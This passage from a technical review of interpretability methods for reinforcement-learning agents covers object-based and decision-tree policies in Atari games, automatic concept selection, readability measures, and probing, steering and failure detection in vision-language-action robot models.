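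Real detectors might also make systematic mistakes, such as consistently missing a small, flickering ball or confusing two similar enemies. Unlike random errors, these don't average out over several screens. Delfosse and colleagues report that detectors trained without labels can replace OCAtari in a finished agent, but the agent then performs worse. A list of objects also leaves out anything that isn't treated as an object. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent has to find its way through a maze, but a list of objects and distances doesn't describe where the walls are.

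### Object-based agents in modified games

In their 2025 study of simplified Atari games, Delfosse and colleagues also tested object-based agents on the same 15 variations that people had played. Colour changes had very little effect on these agents. The tree-based SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games, and across the wider set of variations they had the smallest overall drop of any agent tested, about 20%. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops for all the object-based agents.

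The result for colour reflects the agents' inputs more than what they learned. If an agent receives a list of positions, painting the cars black doesn't change the list. If those positions came from a detector that works from the image, the detector might fail to recognise a black car, and the agent would then fail too.

The drops after gameplay changes are more informative, because in those games the agents received correct information and still acted badly. An agent given a list of objects still has to learn which ones to use, and the Pong shortcut appeared even in agents that received the ball's exact position. A tree's thresholds also come from situations in the original game, so they may be wrong for cars that stand still. Agents can also become more robust without object lists. IMPALA, which learns from pixels, still averaged above the human level on the modified games.

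Another advantage of a readable policy should be that people can predict its failures. Someone with the tree for Freeway could work out what it does when all the cars have stopped, before running the game. The experiments measured how far the scores fell, but not whether a reader of the tree could have predicted the drop. Measuring that would test more directly whether the trees are useful as explanations.

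### Choosing which concepts to include

In SCoBots, people choose the concepts and relations. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes a way to choose concepts automatically. The concepts are yes-or-no statements, such as "the ball is above the middle of the screen". A concept is relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse situations that require different actions.

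In a simple example, an agent moves around a ring of four squares, numbered 1 to 4. It can move left, move right or stay, and it earns a point for each step it spends on square 1 or 3. If it may know only one thing about its position, "the number is even" is ideal, because it should move on even squares and stay on odd ones. "The number is divisible by 3" is worse, because the agent can't distinguish square 1, where it should stay, from squares 2 and 4, where it should move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average return is 9.5 with the first concept and 9.1 with the second.

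To apply this idea to larger problems, Raman and colleagues measure how different two situations are by comparing their action values:

$$D(s,s') = \max_a \left| Q(s,a) - Q(s',a) \right|$$

Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), looks for a set of $k$ concepts that keeps the total of these differences small over all the pairs of situations that the concepts can't distinguish. If $\epsilon$ is the largest difference that remains within any such pair, the best policy that uses only those concepts satisfies

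$$V^*(s) - V_{\text{concepts}}(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the best policy overall. This guarantee is very loose. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the right-hand side is 20,000 times $\epsilon$, so even an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows a loss of 200 points, and a game of Pong can't be lost by more than 21.

Raman and colleagues therefore rely on experiments. They let each method choose a quarter of the available concepts in five environments. When the agent received the true value of every concept, DRS beat random selection and two simple rules in four environments but did poorly in the fifth, Pong. The researchers also tested concepts that a convolutional network predicted from images, which the SCoBots experiments didn't include. Here, DRS or a variant that allows for prediction errors was best or close to it in all four environments tested, including Pong. The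 predictions were at least 95% accurate except in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, where they were 85% accurate.

In Pong, though, agents whose concepts were 95% accurate still fell well short of the best performance. When Raman and colleagues corrected half of the predicted concepts during play, agents with DRS concepts scored highest in every environment, but they led the best alternative by only 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

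These agents are also less readable than they may sound. An agent that uses a quarter of the 228 concepts available for Pong still has 57 inputs, which a network with two layers of 256 units turns into an action. A person can understand each input but not how the network combines them.

DRS probably wouldn't remove the Pong shortcut either. The available concepts include the height of the opponent's paddle, which separates almost the same situations as the height of the ball. Both are relevant to the decision by DRS's measure, and the action values don't show which one the designer would prefer.

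### Trees with unnamed features

Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, build trees for pixel-based agents without an object extractor. A convolutional network condenses the screen into 16 numbers, and SILVER uses *Shapley values* to divide credit for the policy's output among these features. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose the output is 0 with no features, 4 with only A, 2 with only B and 10 with both. A adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 6. B adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4. The two values add up to the output of 10.

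SILVER groups situations with similar Shapley values, making as many groups as there are actions. For each pair of groups, it finds the situation closest to the border between them and looks up what the trained policy does there. It then fits a simple model, such as a tree, to these border cases. The game Road Runner has 18 actions, which makes 153 pairs of groups, so each tree is fitted to only 153 examples.

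In one case, a Road Runner tree chooses action 7 because feature 8 (1,037.385) is more than 399.381, feature 11 (0) is not more than 0.342, feature 7 (0) is not more than 148.991, and feature 8 is also more than 466.391. Anybody can follow these steps, but they don't show whether the agent is running from the coyote or collecting bird seed. To predict what the agent would do if somebody moved the coyote, we would have to run the new screen through the convolutional network. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning and suggest using vision-language models to find meanings for them. Any such meaning would be a new claim about the network that somebody would have to test, as researchers did with the buzzsaw channel in CoinRun.

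It is also doubtful whether the trees describe the original agents. Qian and Zhao measured *fidelity*, the share of situations in which the simple model and the original policy choose the same action. One Road Runner tree outscored the DQN agent it came from but agreed with it only 54.7% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, since several of the 18 actions can have the same effect. Even so, a tree with such low fidelity is better described as a new policy than as an explanation of the old one. High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the copy plays well. A different kind of model, fitted to a PPO agent for Ms. Pac-Man, agreed with it 82.9% of the time but played badly, perhaps because the two disagreed on the moves that mattered.

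Qian and Zhao also ran a user study with 30 people who had training in reinforcement learning. Each participant saw four situations from Ms. Pac-Man together with the tree, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. Qian and Zhao measured their speed, accuracy and trust in the tree. They conclude that the method substantially improves people's understanding, but they report no scores in the main text. Even with scores, the design couldn't support that conclusion, because the study didn't compare the tree with any other explanation, and people can follow a tree's branches without understanding the game. *ReShap* (2026) uses almost the same design with 50 participants, so it has the same problem.

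### Measuring how readable a policy is

User studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for a substitute. They started from *simulatability*, which is how easily a person can work out a single action by hand or read the whole policy. They estimated the first by how long a computer takes to choose an action, and the second by the program's size in bytes. Before measuring, they rewrote every policy as plain Python code that does one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same score however large they were.

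Researchers distilled about 40,000 policies of four types: linear formulas, small neural networks, ordinary decision trees, and decision trees whose tests use weighted sums. Trees chose actions faster than networks did. But a network could be a shorter program than a tree with a similar number of parameters, so which type is more readable depends on what the reader wants to do.

#### Does readability cost performance?

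On simple control tasks, the distilled policies almost always matched the networks they copied. On simulated robots and Atari games, they did worse on average, but this varied a lot between games. In Pong, where the input was a list of 20 numbers, a tree best balanced score and readability, and a more complicated policy could play worse. In Seaquest, where the input had 180 numbers, none of the policies reached the target of 2,000 points. Some object-based agents can pass that target, since Delfosse and colleagues' guided SCoBots averaged 2,411, but that is still far below the human score of 20,182.

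Readable policies don't always perform worse, and how much performance they lose seems to depend mainly on how much information the game requires. Kohler and colleagues found that the number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how long the best policies took to choose an action. These comparisons leave out the work of getting readable inputs, since the Atari policies were given lists of objects. For an agent that has only a camera, getting those inputs may be a bigger problem than the lost performance.

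#### When is a tree too large to read?

Kohler and colleagues' trees had between 4 and 128 nodes. A tree with thousands of nodes is readable one decision at a time but not as a whole. In a balanced tree with 2,048 endings, a single decision takes only 11 tests, but the whole tree contains 2,047. Somebody could easily check why the agent moved up on one screen, but they might have to examine hundreds of branches to find out whether it ever moves away from the ball for no good reason. Delfosse and colleagues mention shallower trees as a possible improvement to SCoBots, which suggests that size is already a concern there.

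The two measures also don't account for whether the inputs mean anything. The Python programs refer to inputs by their position in a list, so a test on the distance to the ball looks the same as a test on "Feature 12". A small tree with meaningless inputs would get an excellent readability score. The measures are useful for comparing policies that use the same named inputs, but not for deciding whether a SILVER tree is easier to understand than a SCoBot.

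A program may be able to check a policy that is too large for a person to read. In a spacecraft-landing game, a program can search for any situation in which the craft is close to the ground and the policy fires an engine that pushes it down. If the program proves that no such situation exists, nobody has to read the whole policy to rule out that mistake. Kohler and colleagues timed such checks on small networks and found that the checks took much longer as the networks grew. Bastani and colleagues had earlier found that trees were faster to check than networks, but Kohler and colleagues point out that the two need different software, which makes the times hard to compare. "Close to the ground" is easy to write as a range of numbers when the inputs are object-based, but for a network that works from pixels, somebody would first have to specify every image in which the craft is close to the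 ground.

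## Explaining large models that control robots from camera images

Most of the agents discussed so far have small networks that learned a single game from scratch. To control robots, researchers increasingly use *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs, which have hundreds of millions or billions of parameters. A VLA takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and outputs movements for the robot's arm and gripper. Developers start from a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

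### Imitation first, sometimes practice afterwards

Most VLAs learn their movements by imitation, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes. An expert guides a robot through a task while a computer records the images and movements. In simplified form, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\pi_\theta(o_t, l),\ a_t\right)\right]$$

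where $o_t$ is the recent images, $l$ the instruction, $a_t$ the recorded movement and $\ell$ a measure of how far the model's output is from it. The formula contains no reward. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, and π0-FAST and π0.5, which have about 3 billion each, all learned this way in the studies below.

Imitation has the same weakness as copying a network into a decision tree, because small errors take the robot into situations that no recording covers. Some developers therefore add a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and is rewarded for success. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises evidence that PPO can make a VLA much better than imitation alone at coping with unfamiliar objects and instructions, and with changes that affect how it carries out a movement, but that the training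 takes far more resources.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, can also go wrong. *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that it could become extremely unstable in large VLAs, and so alternated it with imitation. *VLA-RFT* (2025) had the model practise in a learned simulator, and the model beat strong imitation-trained models after fewer than 400 training steps. These results concern the robot's behaviour, and the studies of internal activity below don't compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show what it changes inside the network.

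### Naming units by the words they favour

Language models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. OpenVLA and π0-FAST use some rare tokens to stand for movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this shared vocabulary to give meanings to single units. In part of each layer, every unit has a fixed *value vector* $w_i$, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation $f_i(x)$:

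$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

A value vector has the same format as the network's final output, so we can calculate which tokens it makes more likely. For one unit, these included "slow", "slowest" and "calm". Häon and colleagues sampled ten units from each layer before and after robot training, and found recognisable patterns at similar rates. The word meanings remained after training, even though the trained model outputs only movements.

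But a unit may favour the word "slow" without affecting the robot's speed. An experiment tested this by fixing the activations of selected units at a high value, whatever the input. In LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, fixing "fast" units made OpenVLA's arm move 27.73% farther on average than fixing "slow" units did. That figure compares the two interventions with each other, not with the unmodified robot.

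They also tested π0-FAST on a real arm. For one task, they trained it on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin at three heights, all with the same instruction. Activating six "low" units gave the lowest paths. In a second task, with recordings at three speeds, activating "slow" units gave the slowest movements. Activating "high", "fast" or random units made little difference. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than activating units.

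In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unmodified movements while the computer calculated what steering would have produced, so the test doesn't show that the robot could finish the task while steered. The training recordings included low and slow movements, so steering may only select among behaviours the model has already learned.

### Splitting activity into features

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more quantities than a layer has units, so each quantity is spread over several units. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is an additional network that turns a layer's activity $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list:

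$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, u_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term makes the rebuilt activity accurate, and the second keeps most features inactive. Suppose a layer has two units, $c$ is zero, and the features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activity (0.6, 0.8) from the third feature at strength 1, or from the other two at strengths 0.6 and 0.8. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so training favours the third feature alone, even if the network was representing two things at once.

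*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports features for movements, meanings and particular memorised episodes. Fine-tuning on larger sets of recordings produced more general features and fewer memorised ones. This partly supports the diversity hypothesis from the CoinRun study, although a general feature isn't necessarily easy to interpret.

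At most one feature in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, argue that this share depends on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged the activity over the whole input before splitting it into features, whereas Ahmed and colleagues kept the activity for each image patch, word and part of the coming movement separate. They also named features by a fixed rule. A feature could be called "gripper closing next" only if that was true at least 90% of the times it was active, including in episodes not used to choose the name. Many names passed, some of them on a task the autoencoder had not been trained on.

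Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, also found that averaging can make the robot fail. While the robot worked, they replaced π0.5's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The robot succeeded 81% of the time when the autoencoder processed each part of the planned movement separately, but only 3% when it processed their average. The averaged version still reproduced over 95% of the variation in its input, so an autoencoder can look accurate by that measure and lose information the robot needs.

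Ahmed and colleagues tested the names they had given features by holding those features at a high value. In OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 movement features, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, activating the feature for one direction instead cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while random features gave 48%. Ahmed and colleagues maintain that the name is still correct, because the feature is active when the robot is about to move that way. But anyone who used the name to predict the intervention's effect would have predicted the opposite of what happened.

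### Does the robot use the scene or replay a path?

Grant and colleagues also copied activity from one task into another, as researchers had done with the maze network, but for whole episodes. They recorded π0.5's activity during one task, then inserted it at every step while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. They replaced the activity in layers 16 and 17 of the *action expert*, a separate part of π0.5 that calculates movements. Excluding near-ties, the robot's movements were closer to those of the recorded task 99.6% of the time.

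On a real arm, copied activity made the robot do the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size did so at most once in 23 attempts. When the object was 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording, the robot reached for the old position in all 50 attempts.

They conclude that the model has learned paths tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why VLAs often fail when somebody moves an object slightly. The experiment shows only that the final layers encode a movement to a particular place, not that the whole model ignores where things are. Layers 16 and 17 appear to be the last two of the expert's 18, so hardly any computation remains that could adapt the movement to the new scene. The copied activity also came from a time when the object was at the old position. Without the copied activity, the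 robot went to the moved object.

Changing the instruction gives clearer evidence of narrow learning. On tasks where the scene largely reveals what to do, a variant of OpenVLA succeeded 96% of the time with no instruction. π0.5 depended more on the instruction. Removing it cut the success rate from 91.0% to 31.6% on these tasks, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the scene was ambiguous. But when told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

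Linear probes could still identify with over 99% accuracy what kind of instruction each model had received, so the models encoded this information even when it hardly affected their behaviour. The scene can therefore act as a shortcut, like the opponent's paddle in Pong, because during training it usually indicates the same movement as the instruction.

### Predicting failure from internal activity

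In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA on the ten longest LIBERO tasks. They ran each task 50 times, and the robot succeeded in 51.6% of attempts. They averaged the activity of an early layer over the image and used a sparse autoencoder to split it into 2,048 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. A simple classifier then used each feature's average over the last 40 steps to predict whether the attempt would fail.

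They measured performance with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The features scored 0.81 on attempts not used to train the classifier, and the original activity scored 0.80. Early and midway through attempts, both were also more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome at that step.

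Neither comparison shows whether the classifier detected anything beyond the difficulty of the task. The success rate was 80% for putting a book in a desk caddy but 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove, and the image usually reveals which task it is. Ranking the 500 attempts only by the published success rate for their task would give an AUROC of about 0.70. The classifier scored 0.68 in the first 80 steps, so its early predictions may reflect little more than the task. Timing probably also raises the overall score of 0.81, because failed attempts always run to the time limit and so supply most of the late frames.

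A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states and let the robot continue four times from each. They defined the *point of no return* as the moment after which the robot's estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%. With four continuations, this means that none succeeded. Before this point, the features scored 0.71 and the original activity 0.65, with overlapping margins of error. The table shows the results at different alarm thresholds.

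| Predicted chance of failure that triggers the alarm | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Some individual features seemed to indicate failure. Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was strongest, 29 failed, across four tasks. This feature tended to stay active while the arm was nearly motionless beside the object it was supposed to pick up. For each of three other features, 29 of the top 30 attempts also failed, but all of those attempts came from the moka pot task, where about 26 of every 30 attempts fail anyway.

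Rogers and colleagues describe these features as markers of failure, not causes. Feature 480 may only detect that the arm is stuck. To test whether the feature also helps keep the arm stuck, researchers could switch it off during such a failure and see whether the robot starts moving again.

### From an alarm to a diagnosis

SAFE, a failure detector that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns to recognise from a VLA's internal activity that a task is failing. Ahmed and colleagues point out that most such detectors produce a single score, so an alarm doesn't show what went wrong.

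Their own detector, MIND, calculates its score from named features. It tracks how much each one has been active lately and how often it switches on and off. The score is a weighted sum of these measurements, so its difference from the average score in successful attempts splits exactly into contributions:

$$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j)$$

Here $z_{t,j}$ is measurement $j$ at step $t$, $\bar{z}_j$ is its average in successful attempts, and $w_j$ is its weight. Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. The robot might have misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports an early decision to close. A language model turns the largest contributions into a short note.

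MIND detected π0.5's failures in simulation almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a detector that used all the activity. But the notes gave the right kind of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and a third of the π0.5 cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these errors to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover every stage of a task. On a real robot, the notes were right in 3 of 8 cases, and the main detectors did not clearly do better than guessing.

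Even an accurate breakdown of the detector's score may not explain the failure, because a feature that usually accompanies failures can raise the score without contributing to them.

### What carries over from small networks

Probes, activation editing and changes to the scene all work on VLAs, but the results are harder to interpret. Removing one feature made the CoinRun agent much worse at avoiding buzzsaws, but Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature from VLAs had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tested, depending on the model. This is probably because several features carry the same information, so a model may use a feature even if removing it has no effect.

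Researchers are still far from completely explaining networks this large, even language models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted its focus from fully understanding networks to research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months.

Some explanation methods don't work when a robot's movements are continuous. SARFA and HIGHLIGHTS compare the values of a few possible actions, but a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, and a VLA trained only by imitation doesn't estimate values. Häon and colleagues' method needs units whose output translates into tokens, so it doesn't directly apply to an action expert that produces numbers. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) instead links features to events in the robot's behaviour.

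Models that represent movements as tokens have a different problem, because a slight error in an autoencoder's reconstruction of their activity can change which token they output. Grant and colleagues found that inserting an autoencoder at any layer of the original OpenVLA except the last reduced its success rate to zero.

The hardest obstacle to remove may be that the real world can't be reset. Rogers and colleagues needed 3,509 continuations from saved states to estimate when failures became unavoidable, and nobody can return a real kitchen to exactly the same state thousands of times. Failures on real robots also produce little data, because people intervene. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the operator stopped the arm about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames from failed attempts showed the failure.

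Learned simulators like the one in *VLA-RFT* could give researchers a world they can reset, but they may be least accurate in the unusual situations that experimenters want to create. If a simulated cup vanished, as balls did in the Pong simulators, researchers could learn nothing about the robot from its failure to grasp the cup.
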